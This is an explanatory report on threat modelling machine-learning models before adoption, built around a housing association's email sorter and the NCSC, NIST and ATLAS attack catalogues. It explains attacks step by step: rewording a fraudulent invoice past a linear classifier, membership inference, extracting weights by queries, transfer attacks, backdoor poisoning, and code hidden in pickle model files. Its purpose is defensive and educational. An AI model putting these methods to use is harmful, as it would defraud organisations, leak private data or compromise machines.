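# Threat modelling of machine-learning models before adoption, and the NCSC principles for the security of machine learning

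## What is threat modelling, and why do it before choosing a model?

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what in a system needs protecting, who might attack it, by what route and with what effect, and to decide what the owner will do about each route. The written record is called a threat model. Fifteen practitioners define threat modelling in the Threat Modeling Manifesto (*What is threat modeling?*) as analysing "representations of a system" for security and privacy concerns. A whiteboard sketch counts as a representation, so the work can begin long before the system exists.

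A machine-learning model is software that has learned its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. It is a different kind of thing from a threat model, though the shared word causes some confusion. Many organisations now get these models from someone else. Adoption is the decision to make a particular model part of a system, and much of that system's security depends on what the organisation asked beforehand.

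The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps businesses, public bodies and individuals protect online services and devices. It published its *Principles for the security of machine learning* in August 2022. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, it published a revised edition, now titled *Machine learning principles*, on 22 May 2024.

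### The vocabulary, on a small example

Suppose a housing association wants software to sort each email sent to its public address into one of four folders: repairs, complaints, invoices or junk. Each team works only from its own folder, and the finance team pays any invoice in its folder that looks right.

The UK Government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* defines an asset as something of value to a person, business or organisation. The association's assets include the messages, which contain tenants' addresses and sometimes their medical details, and the password the sorter uses to open the mailbox. The tenants' chance of getting a burst pipe fixed the same day is also an asset.

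A threat is an event or actor that could do harm, such as a power cut or a fraudster who sends false invoices. Of these, only the fraudster is an attacker, meaning someone who intends to cause harm. An attacker could also be an insider, such as a contractor who prepares the sorter's training examples.

NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, a system or a process that an attacker may exploit. The sorter, for instance, might file any message with a plausible order number as an invoice. A risk joins these together as a possible future outcome, described by its likelihood and the damage it would do. If two false invoices a year got through at £4,000 each, the expected loss would be £8,000 a year. A week of misfiled repair requests might be much less likely but do much more damage. For a new kind of component the likelihoods are usually rough guesses,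 and many organisations settle for "low", "medium" and "high".

Security people sort the damage under three headings, two of which are confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means only people with permission see the information, and it fails if a stranger reads the tenants' mail. Availability means the service works when someone needs it, and it fails if the sorter stops on a Monday morning and leaves 600 messages unsorted.

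Integrity is hard to check here because an attacker can tamper with the training examples before the model file exists. The lexicon defines integrity as the need to ensure that nobody has changed information, by accident or on purpose, and that the information is accurate and complete. The buyer can confirm that the file has not changed since its release and still have a sorter that misfiles as the attacker intended.

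### The four questions

Most threat modelling is now based on four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) traces them to work at Microsoft and dates their wording to between 2006 and 2014.

The first question is "What are we working on?" The association might answer with a drawing of the mail server, the code that fetches each message, the model, the four folders, and the finance clerk who uses one of them. The next question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately plain so that people with no security training can answer it. The clerk, for example, may well know more than the engineers about what false invoices look like.

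The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack objects to narrowing this to "how will we fix it?", because an organisation can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The association could mitigate the fraud by matching every invoice against an order before paying, or eliminate that route for fraud by leaving invoices out of the automatic sorting. It would probably accept that some junk mail ends up among the complaints.

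The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses "good enough job", which is an easier standard for beginners. Shostack, one of the manifesto's fifteen signatories, thinks the softer phrase distracts from the long term.

He also changed "building" to "working on" in the first question, which reads "What are you building?" in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to his textbook. He came to think that "building" encourages a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, while "working on" directs it to the part it can still change.

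Practitioners disagree about who should do threat modelling. The manifesto says everyone should. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* calls it a highly technical activity for cyber security specialists, with input from the team that runs the service. Machine-learning projects give some support to both views, because few security specialists know how training works and, as the NCSC observes, data-science courses do not always teach security.

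### What a model is, and three ways to get one

A model consists of an architecture and weights, and depends on ordinary code to run it. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of the model's arithmetic, including how many steps there are and which results feed into which steps. The weights are the numbers that training fills in, millions of them in a modest text classifier and billions in a large language model. The code turns each message into numbers, runs the arithmetic and acts on the result.

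For one email, the sorter's model might produce four scores: 0.91 for repairs, 0.05 for complaints, 0.03 for invoices and 0.01 for junk. The surrounding code then moves the message to the repairs folder. The same code might send any message whose top score is below 0.8 to a person. That threshold is outside the model, and a programmer can read, test and change it quickly. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R, a data science researcher at the NCSC, suggests using this outer layer for protection, with fixed rules that block damaging actions, because no model exists in isolation.

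*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) divides an attacker's possible targets into learned models, data, software infrastructure, the environment in which the software runs, and hardware. A buyer who compares only models therefore examines just one of these five kinds of target.

*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, by Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists three ways to get a model: training a new one, using an existing one, or accessing one through an external API. An API is a connection that lets one program use another over a network.

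The association could train its own model. Staff would label several thousand old emails, and a training program would adjust the model's weights until its outputs mostly matched the labels. Alternatively, the association could download a pre-trained model, one that someone else has already trained, from a model hub (a public site for sharing models) such as Hugging Face. It would probably then fine-tune that model by training it further on a smaller set of its own emails. Or it could rent access to a hosted model, sending each message to the supplier's computers and getting back a folder name.

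The routes overlap in practice. Collecting and labelling data is expensive, so, as the NCSC notes, people who train their own models often rely on third-party datasets.

### Why learned components are harder to secure

Software security ordinarily starts with understanding how a component works. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports that Kate S, the NCSC's data science research lead, made this point when the principles first came out. An owner who understands a component can test it for vulnerabilities, then fix or accept them. That understanding is often missing with machine learning, because a model's internal logic comes from data and even the people who trained the model may be unable to explain it.

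The housing association's sorter learns from labelled emails how to separate complaints from repair requests, so nobody writes that rule in code. If the person labelling the emails puts every angry message about damp under complaints, the sorter will send urgent damp repairs there too, and reading the code won't reveal the mistake. A malicious labeller could cause the same problem deliberately. The NCSC warns that whoever creates, processes and labels the data has direct influence over the model's behaviour. UKAuthority also summarises a subtler concern from Kate S, that quirks in the training data may shape behaviour in ways nobody considered, and an attacker may find the inputs that trigger it.

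There is also no full specification to check the model against. If someone could write down exactly what makes a message a complaint, the association could program that rule and would not need a model. The labelled examples are the closest thing to a specification, but they don't show how to classify messages unlike them.

That leaves testing, but no one can test every input. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, forms. Most of these are gibberish, but an attacker can send gibberish. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but a programmer can usually read the code and see that every message from a blocked address takes the same path, so one test covers millions of messages. It is seldom possible to reason this way from a model's weights.

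Testing a model on a random sample of messages gives limited assurance about deliberate attacks. Suppose the association tries the sorter on 10,000 messages picked at random from its real mail and finds no errors. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that the error rate on mail of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to a message that a fraudster has reworded twenty times to reach the invoices folder, because such a message is not a random pick from the mail.

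Some models also keep learning while in use. Each retraining produces a new version with its own behaviour, so the owner has to reassess the model's security. Kate S pointed out that some applications could require this several times a day.

### What the choice of model settles

*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) gives the usual argument for early threat modelling, which is that fixing a problem during development costs less than reworking a design already in service. Shostack compares this to the carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. He adds that late changes can be worse in software than in carpentry, because changing one program's file formats or interfaces affects every program that depends on them. He argues from analogy and long practice, and doesn't put a figure on the saving.

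Another reason to do threat modelling before choosing a machine-learning model is that the choice determines whom the organisation must trust, what it can inspect and what it can change later.

If the association rents a hosted model, it sends tenants' mail to another company and has to trust that company's staff, defences and suppliers. It can study the model's answers but usually cannot examine the weights. The supplier may update or withdraw the model whenever it chooses. If the association cancels the contract, it still cannot take back the mail it has already sent.

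With a downloaded model, the association can keep its mail in-house and use the same file for as long as it likes. But it has to trust whoever trained the model, whoever posted it, and training data that neither may have described. The association can open the file, but the contents are mostly numbers. Martin R adds that downloading a pre-trained model carries risks like those of running any code from the internet. Training a model in-house gives the association the most control but requires the most skill, and it still relies on its labellers and on other people's software libraries.

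NCSC and CISA acknowledge that organisations building on an external AI component typically lack the visibility or expertise to evaluate its risks fully, and conclude that suppliers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. A buyer can reasonably demand this of a supplier, and has much more leverage to do so before signing a contract than after.

There is some evidence that people ask narrower security questions once a supplier is in place. In the interviews for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), participants who relied heavily on outside providers, such as cloud services, limited their threat modelling to whether the provider's security features were sufficient. The study concerned software in general, but the same could happen with a hosted model. A team might check the supplier's settings without asking whether tenants' medical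 details should be sent to the supplier at all.

Some choices of model are easier to reverse. If the surrounding code only sends text and receives a folder name, replacing one hosted model with another might take an afternoon. Replacement tends to get harder with use, as engineers fine-tune the model and set thresholds to match its outputs, and as people stop checking its work, like the finance clerk who has seen no false invoice for six months.

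Starting early also lets an organisation decide against using a model. The questions in the NCSC's 2022 edition begin after an organisation has decided to develop a machine-learning system. NCSC and CISA later asked providers to be confident first that AI suits the task. A list of known suppliers' addresses might handle the association's invoices well enough without machine learning. Kate S cautioned that not using machine learning where it is appropriate can also carry wider risks.

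### Is an early threat model just guesswork?

A sceptic may say that a threat model made before there is a design is largely guesswork. Nobody knows yet which parts will connect to which, so the team will imagine dozens of attacks on a system it never builds. Practitioners take this objection seriously. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* says that many methods demand exhaustive analysis up front, which does not match how modern software teams work. *Agile Threat Modelling*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, lists what teams say after trying it that way, including "Takes too long" and "We never finished!"

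The usual advice is to start small and revise. The Home Office's *Threat modelling* tells the department's engineers not to get bogged down in large upfront models. The NCSC asks for a high-level threat model first, which developers refine as they build and update as they learn of new attacks. The Government Security Group wants threat modelling for British government services repeated whenever a design change affects security or a new threat appears. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by researchers who write tests for AI systems, accepts that defining every threat model beforehand is often unfeasible, and reports that repeated refinement can work very well once the core needs are clear.

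A threat model would need revising even if the design never changed, because attackers improve. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. By December it was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

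Still, revision answers only part of the complaint. A team can redraw a diagram at any time, but a signed contract and a year of forwarded mail are harder to undo, so the first version has to be right about whatever will be hard to change once a model is chosen. An organisation can know most of those things early. The association does not yet know where it will set its threshold or how the code will handle attachments. It does know that tenants write to it about their health, that its finance team pays the invoices that arrive in one folder, and that a fraudster would gain by getting a message there. It knows enough to start asking a supplier who else will see the mail, and to keep a person checking invoices before they are paid.

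## In what ways can a machine-learning model be attacked?

A team that asks "What can go wrong?" can start from the catalogues of attacks on machine-learning models that researchers and government agencies have published. A British buyer is most likely to come across three of them. They overlap a good deal, but each sorts the attacks differently, and some leave out things that could well happen to the housing association's email sorter.

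### Three catalogues

The NCSC's catalogue is a 2026 paper on adversarial machine learning, the name for attacks that exploit weaknesses peculiar to the way people build, train and run models. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, it has seven classes:

- model characterisation (finding out what a model is and how it behaves)
- model inversion (working back from a model to the data behind it)
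- training data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from)
- malicious model training (building the harm in during training)
- model input manipulation (sending inputs designed to produce a wrong or harmful result)
- model artifact manipulation (altering the saved model or its files)
- model hardware attacks (going through the machines that run the model)

The NCSC links each class to one or more of eight goals an attacker might have. These include scouting out a system, making it perform worse, wasting its resources, planting hidden behaviour in a model, avoiding detection, taking data, and getting further into the surrounding system.

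The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has a more detailed catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces things like text and images. The email sorter is predictive. The catalogue groups attacks on predictive systems by whether the attacker is trying to break availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy here covers secrets about the model as well as about the people in its training data. For generative systems, it adds a fourth heading, misuse, which covers attempts to get round the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. Prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions, appears under several headings.

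Each attack in the NIST catalogue has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so a buyer and a supplier can be sure they mean the same attack. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking for corrections before copying identifiers into a contract.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as give answers, and adds an index of attacks on them. It also replaces the 2025 edition's "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which will confuse readers who search for the old term.

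*ATLAS* (2020), by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, follows the attacker's progress. Its July 2026 version has sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's goals along the way, and lists techniques for achieving each one. The association's fraudster might begin with "Reconnaissance", by reading a blog post in which the association's engineers name the model they use. Downloading a copy of the same model would be "Resource Development", and testing false invoices on that copy would be "AI Attack Staging". The last tactic is "Impact". MITRE observes there that business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them, as they would if the finance team paid a false invoice on time.

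All but two of the sixteen ATLAS tactics, "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging", have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyber attacks. This breadth makes ATLAS a useful addition to the NCSC and NIST catalogues, which both treat ordinary cyber attacks as a separate subject. Somebody who steals the mailbox password, for example, can read every tenant's mail without interacting with the model. ATLAS covers this under "Credential Access", but a team working only from the NIST index could miss it. The 2022 edition of the NCSC principles already referred readers to ATLAS.

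The table matches the classes by name and subject. The fit is loose in places.

| NCSC class | Closest classes in Vassilev and colleagues | Closest tactics in MITRE's ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model characterisation | Model extraction; prompt extraction | Reconnaissance; Discovery |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Exfiltration |
| Training data poisoning | Data, clean-label, targeted and backdoor poisoning | AI Attack Staging; Persistence |
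| Malicious model training | Model poisoning | AI Attack Staging; Persistence |
| Model input manipulation | Evasion; energy-latency attacks; prompt injection | AI Attack Staging; Defense Evasion |
| Model artifact manipulation | Supply-chain model poisoning | Execution; Persistence |
| Model hardware attacks | None | None specific to hardware |

The last row is probably empty because there is so little research. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC wants more work on hardware attacks and malicious model training, and that it considers many of the defences specific to machine learning immature.

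### What the attacker controls and knows

A list of attacks is of limited use until the team knows who could carry out each one. Vassilev and colleagues address this by considering what an attacker controls: the training data, the model's weights, the source code, the inputs the model receives in use, or only the ability to send queries and see the answers.

Inputs are the easiest thing for an attacker to control in the association's case. Its email address is public, so anybody can attempt model input manipulation, whoever made the model. One version of this, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that make a model do as much computation as possible. This would slow down sorting on the association's own server. With a hosted model, it might also increase the association's bill if the supplier charges by the amount of computation.

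An attacker needs control of some training data to poison a model. If the association trains the sorter itself, the attacker could be one of its labellers or, if the sorter is retrained on incoming mail, anyone who writes in. If the model comes from a third party, the association may never be able to identify the people who could have poisoned it. Malicious model training requires control of the training process, so the attacker would be an insider or intruder if the association trains the model, and otherwise the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems. Either attack can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker can then simply email the trigger to the association's public address.

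Anyone who can alter a model's files between training and use can carry out artifact manipulation, including a stranger who uploads a doctored copy to a model hub. Some file formats can also carry executable code. Hardware attackers generally need physical or privileged access to the machines, or need to be customers sharing the same machines as their target. A buyer of a hosted model controls neither the model's files nor the hardware it runs on.

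"The supplier" may also be several organisations. In guidance that the NCSC co-sealed, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out that vendors often source training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services from others, and that each component may introduce its own vulnerabilities.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, they can send inputs and see answers but know little or nothing else. Grey-box attacks are in between. CyBOK, a reference work on cyber security, calls these levels perfect, zero and partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system copes with the worst case.

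Downloading a model from a public hub makes that worst case more likely, because the attacker can download the same model. If the supplier hosts the model, neither the fraudster nor the association can see its weights, but anyone who opens an account with the supplier can usually query the model.

### Evasion, with a worked example

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers had demonstrated it by 2004 on linear classifiers in spam filters. A linear classifier is simple enough that a person can work out an attack by hand.

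Suppose the sorter uses one to choose between the invoices folder and junk. It starts each message's score at −0.5, adds a fixed weight for each phrase it finds, and files the message as an invoice if the score is above zero.

| Phrase | Weight | First draft | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "payment due" | +1.0 | present | present |
| "new bank details" | −1.8 | present | present |
| "urgent" | −1.4 | present | absent |
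| "order number" | +1.6 | absent | present |
| Total, including −0.5 | | −2.7 | +0.3 |

The fraudster's first draft scores −2.7 and goes to the junk folder. Removing "urgent" raises the score to −1.3. Adding an invented order number raises it to +0.3, and the message reaches the finance clerk. The fraudster keeps "new bank details" even though the phrase lowers the score by 1.8 points, because without it the money would not go to the fraudster's account.

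The classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the starting value. Changing the inputs by δ changes the total by w·δ. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, they shift the total most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight, or doing the reverse. The total then shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so small changes add up when there are many inputs. For example, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Altering every pixel by 0.02 in this way, which few people would notice, shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

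An attacker who has a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows how fast the score would change if each input moved slightly. The network has no single fixed weight for each input, but the gradient serves as a set of weights for small changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method uses the gradient to change the inputs in one step. Stronger methods take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within a limit. Text is harder to attack this way than images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and the message still has to make sense to the clerk.

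An attacker who doesn't have the weights can still experiment by sending inputs and observing the results. If a service reports its scores, the fraudster can remove "urgent", see the total change from −2.7 to −1.3, and conclude that the word lowered the score by 1.4 points. If the fraudster can see only which folder was chosen, perhaps because each team sends a different automatic reply, they have to search for the smallest change that flips the decision. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A busy hosted service might not notice that many, though a housing association might well notice a thousand odd emails.

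Real attackers often use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that referred uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample contains only uncertain cases, so it can't show how many pages the detector confidently misclassified. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. A buyer's tests should include simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

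Defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past thirteen published defences by tailoring attacks to each one. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds evasive examples with their correct labels to the training data, has resisted attacks better, but it is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The association could do this with a model it trains or fine-tunes. With a hosted model, it may only be able to ask whether the supplier has done it and whether anyone tested the result with attacks tailored to the defence.

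### Membership inference

Privacy attacks use a model's answers to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a particular letter, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Membership alone can reveal private information, such as a person's diagnosis if the model was trained on patients in a study of a rare disease.

The attack relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, which can make them more confident about examples they have seen. In a common version, the attacker gathers similar records and trains several imitation models, known as shadow models, on some of them while holding the rest back. The attacker then compares each shadow model's confidence on the records it was trained on with its confidence on the others, and picks a threshold that separates the two groups reasonably well. Finally,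 the attacker submits the record of interest to the real model and checks which side of the threshold its confidence falls on.

Suppose 90% of the records used in training score above 0.95, compared with 30% of other records. If the attacker initially thinks there is an even chance that a record was used, a score above 0.95 raises that probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if the attacker is searching a large set in which only one record in a hundred was used, the same score gives a probability of about 3%. So this attack would be much more worrying for someone whose record the attacker already suspects was used than for people picked at random.

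Other attacks on the list include reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to recover the training data itself, and property inference, in which the attacker tries to learn facts about the whole dataset, such as what fraction of the records have some sensitive attribute.

Query access is often enough for membership inference, so a customer of the same hosted service could attempt it. If the association downloads a model, the records at risk are at first those of strangers. Once it fine-tunes the model on its own mail, its tenants' records are at risk too, and it would need to consider this carefully before sharing the fine-tuned model. With a hosted model, the association should find out whether the supplier trains on customers' messages, because other customers could then be querying a model trained on tenants' letters. A supplier's promise that the training data was encrypted doesn't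 rule out a leak. Vassilev and colleagues explain that techniques that keep data confidential during training can still produce a model that leaks information through its answers.

### Model extraction

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to reproduce the model itself. They send it a range of inputs, record the outputs, and use the pairs to work out its weights or train a copy. They then compare the copy with the original on new inputs and send more queries where the outputs differ.

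An attacker could copy the linear classifier above with five queries if the service reported the exact total. A blank message returns the starting value, −0.5. The other four messages each contain a different one of the four phrases, and subtracting the starting value from each total gives that phrase's weight. A large neural network has far too many weights for this method, so an attacker would usually settle for a copy that gives similar answers.

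Anyone who can query a model and see its answers can try to copy it. A supplier stands to lose a product that was expensive to train, so it may limit or monitor queries. The association has less to lose commercially, and if it uses a public model, only the changes made by its fine-tuning are secret. The risk for the association is that a fraudster can practise on a good copy.

### Transfer attacks

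In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute for the target model, carries out a white-box evasion attack on the substitute, and sends the successful input to the target. Researchers used a related approach to evade the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company. They trained a shadow model and learned from it what would get through the real system. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a research demonstration rather than a criminal attack.

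Attacks can transfer between models because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. In some experiments, the attackers relied on a group of substitute models and never queried the target. In others, researchers found small alterations that fooled an image classifier on most pictures and also worked on networks with different architectures. Whether an attack transfers depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

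Third-party models make an attack easier, because a public base model is a ready-made substitute for every product fine-tuned from it. In the simplest case, the developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains only a new final step. The base model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the final step uses those numbers to choose a folder. Suppose the base model turns a genuine contractor's invoice into (0.80, 0.30) and a fraudulent one into (0.10, 0.90). The fraudster runs their own copy of the base model and rewords the fraudulent message until the model turns it into (0.79, 0.31). The association's final step is private, but it now receives almost the same numbers for both messages, so it will put them in the same folder unless the genuine invoice was a borderline case.

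Fine-tuning that alters all the weights weakens this argument, because the reworded message may no longer come out at (0.79, 0.31). The amount of protection depends on how much the weights have changed. The experiments that Vassilev and colleagues describe mostly involve models trained separately, so they support the general idea but don't measure this case. Still, a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base, and it would be unwise to assume that training on a few thousand housing emails has made it very different.

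The preparation also leaves few traces. The fraudster can try 50,000 wordings on a home computer and send the association one email, so any defence that looks for suspicious numbers of queries will miss the attack. MITRE notes that offline techniques are hard to mitigate for this reason. It also notes that organisations often train open-source architectures further on their own data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic substitute. ATLAS gives its highest maturity rating, "Realized", to acquiring public AI artifacts such as models and datasets.

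The association could decline to say which base model it uses, which would slow down a casual fraudster but wouldn't stop one who tried the five most popular models in turn. A popular model reassures buyers because thousands of other people have used it without obvious trouble, but its popularity also gives attackers more reason to prepare an attack that may work against all of those users.

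## Can a model file attack the computer that loads it?

A fraudster who wants the housing association's mailbox password can hide code in a model file and post it on a hub, instead of trying to fool the email sorter. If an engineer at the association downloads the file to try it out, the code can run as soon as the engineer loads the file, before the model sorts any messages. The code can then read or change anything on the computer that the engineer can. The association faces this risk mainly with downloaded models. A hosted model's file loads on the supplier's machines, so the supplier has to deal with the risk first.

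### Why loading a file can run code

Serialisation means saving a model as a file that a program can load later. A model in use is held in the computer's memory as weights and the software objects that arrange them into layers. Serialisation turns these into a string of bytes, and loading the file rebuilds them.

Most machine-learning developers work in the programming language Python, which has a built-in serialisation tool called pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions that Python carries out one by one until it reaches a stop instruction. Most of these instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list, but some import a function or class by name, and others call it with arguments from the file. Genuine models need these instructions. For example, to rebuild a layer that takes in 768 numbers and returns four scores,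 the file might name the layer's class and supply the sizes 768 and 4. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it in the same way.

Running code is therefore part of how pickle works, and no update will remove it. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) notes the warning in Python's documentation that pickle data from an untrusted source can run arbitrary code. The NCSC notes that attackers can exploit a model file without affecting the model itself, so the association could test the sorter, find it accurate and never learn that code in the file had copied the association's passwords.

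In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 105,000 models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs. One of the 41 was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2 and gave a stranger remote control of any computer that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. The file was about 10 kilobytes, while a real model of that description would need about 300 megabytes of weights, so its size alone would have been enough to raise suspicion.

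### What each format can contain

One way to avoid the problem is to keep instructions out of the file. A file in the safetensors format contains weights and little else, so the program that loads it must get the model's architecture elsewhere, usually from a widely used software library. Other formats conveniently restore the whole model with a single command, but the file then has to describe the architecture as well. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the more a format can express, the more opportunities it gives an attacker.

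PyTorch and Keras, in the table, are frameworks (software libraries for building and running models). ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks.

| Format | What a file can contain | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Weights, architecture and Python instructions of any kind | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch file, loaded as weights only | Pickle instructions, but the loader accepts only weights and simple values | Only through a flaw in the loader |
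| Keras (.keras) | Weights, a text description of the architecture and sometimes Python code | Yes with safe mode off; otherwise only through a flaw |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of operations from a limited list | Unlikely, though external libraries can extend the list |
| safetensors | Weights | No, by design |

A weights-only file protects the association only if the architecture code comes from a source it trusts. If an engineer downloads a safetensors file and also runs architecture code from the same stranger, the association is little safer. A weights-only format also doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

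Pickle is still common despite the alternatives. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a buyer can't rely on avoiding pickle by choosing only well-known publishers.

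### Six flaws in "safe" loading

Digregorio and colleagues investigated whether the tools that promise to load models safely do so. They examined how five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save and load models, and how five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub) distribute them. Hugging Face was the only hub that documented any scanning of model files. PyTorch Hub can fetch and run Python code from any public repository the user names, with no automatic check.

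The researchers then concentrated on two tools that offer both a complete model and some protection: Keras's safe mode and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and rebuild it from that description. By studying the source code, the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, that all allowed a malicious file to run code of the attacker's choosing.

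The Keras loader barely checked which Python functions a file could name, so a file could call functions unrelated to machine learning. Keras responded by restricting files to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then showed that a file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off during loading. The third flaw was easy to exploit because Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when a user loaded a file in the older HDF5 format.

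Two of the Skops flaws arose because the safety check examined one part of the description and the loader acted on another. The third was in a feature that writes documentation for a model. If a file was not in Skops's own format, this feature loaded it with a pickle-based tool without warning.

The developers have fixed all six, and an organisation that uses these tools needs at least Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. But fixes can take a long time to reach users. After the release of Keras 3.9.0, which contained the first of these fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

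The danger of a JSON model file lies in what the loader does with it, even though JSON contains only data and so looks safer than pickle. Google's security team at first declined to act on the HDF5 flaw, saying that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. In a private exchange about one of the Keras flaws, it wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras team fixed the HDF5 flaw anyway.

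### How a label affects trust

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without saying that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cyber security.

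The 53 respondents looked at short programs that loaded a shared model, and rated how comfortable they would be running each one, from 1 to 10. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 respondents were worried about the file running code. With safe mode on, the average was 7.8 and eight were worried, four of them security specialists. PyTorch's weights-only setting made less difference, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and cutting the number who were worried from 28 to 13. Both increases in the average were statistically significant. Thirty-nine respondents said that hubs with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

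The Keras setting increased people's comfort more than the PyTorch setting did, although the PyTorch setting is stricter about what it will load. The researchers suggest that the name "safe mode" may be part of the reason, and that people may see a risk in having to supply the architecture separately, as the PyTorch setting requires. The survey can't separate these explanations. Measuring the effect of the name alone would require showing people the same setting under a more neutral name. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe mode blocks the simplest attack on Keras. Still, most of this small group stopped worrying about code execution once safe mode was on, even though it had three serious flaws.

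### What scanners check and how often they are wrong

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Its antivirus program, ClamAV, catches many dangerous files but, as Hugging Face acknowledges, doesn't cover pickle exploits, so Hugging Face also uses a free tool, PickleScan, to list the functions that each pickle file imports. Two security companies supply further scanners. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a file, because such code is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's scanner checks for known exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's page on Protect AI. Trail of Bits, which makes a competing scanner called Fickling, points out in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that users see the result as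 a small tag next to the file.

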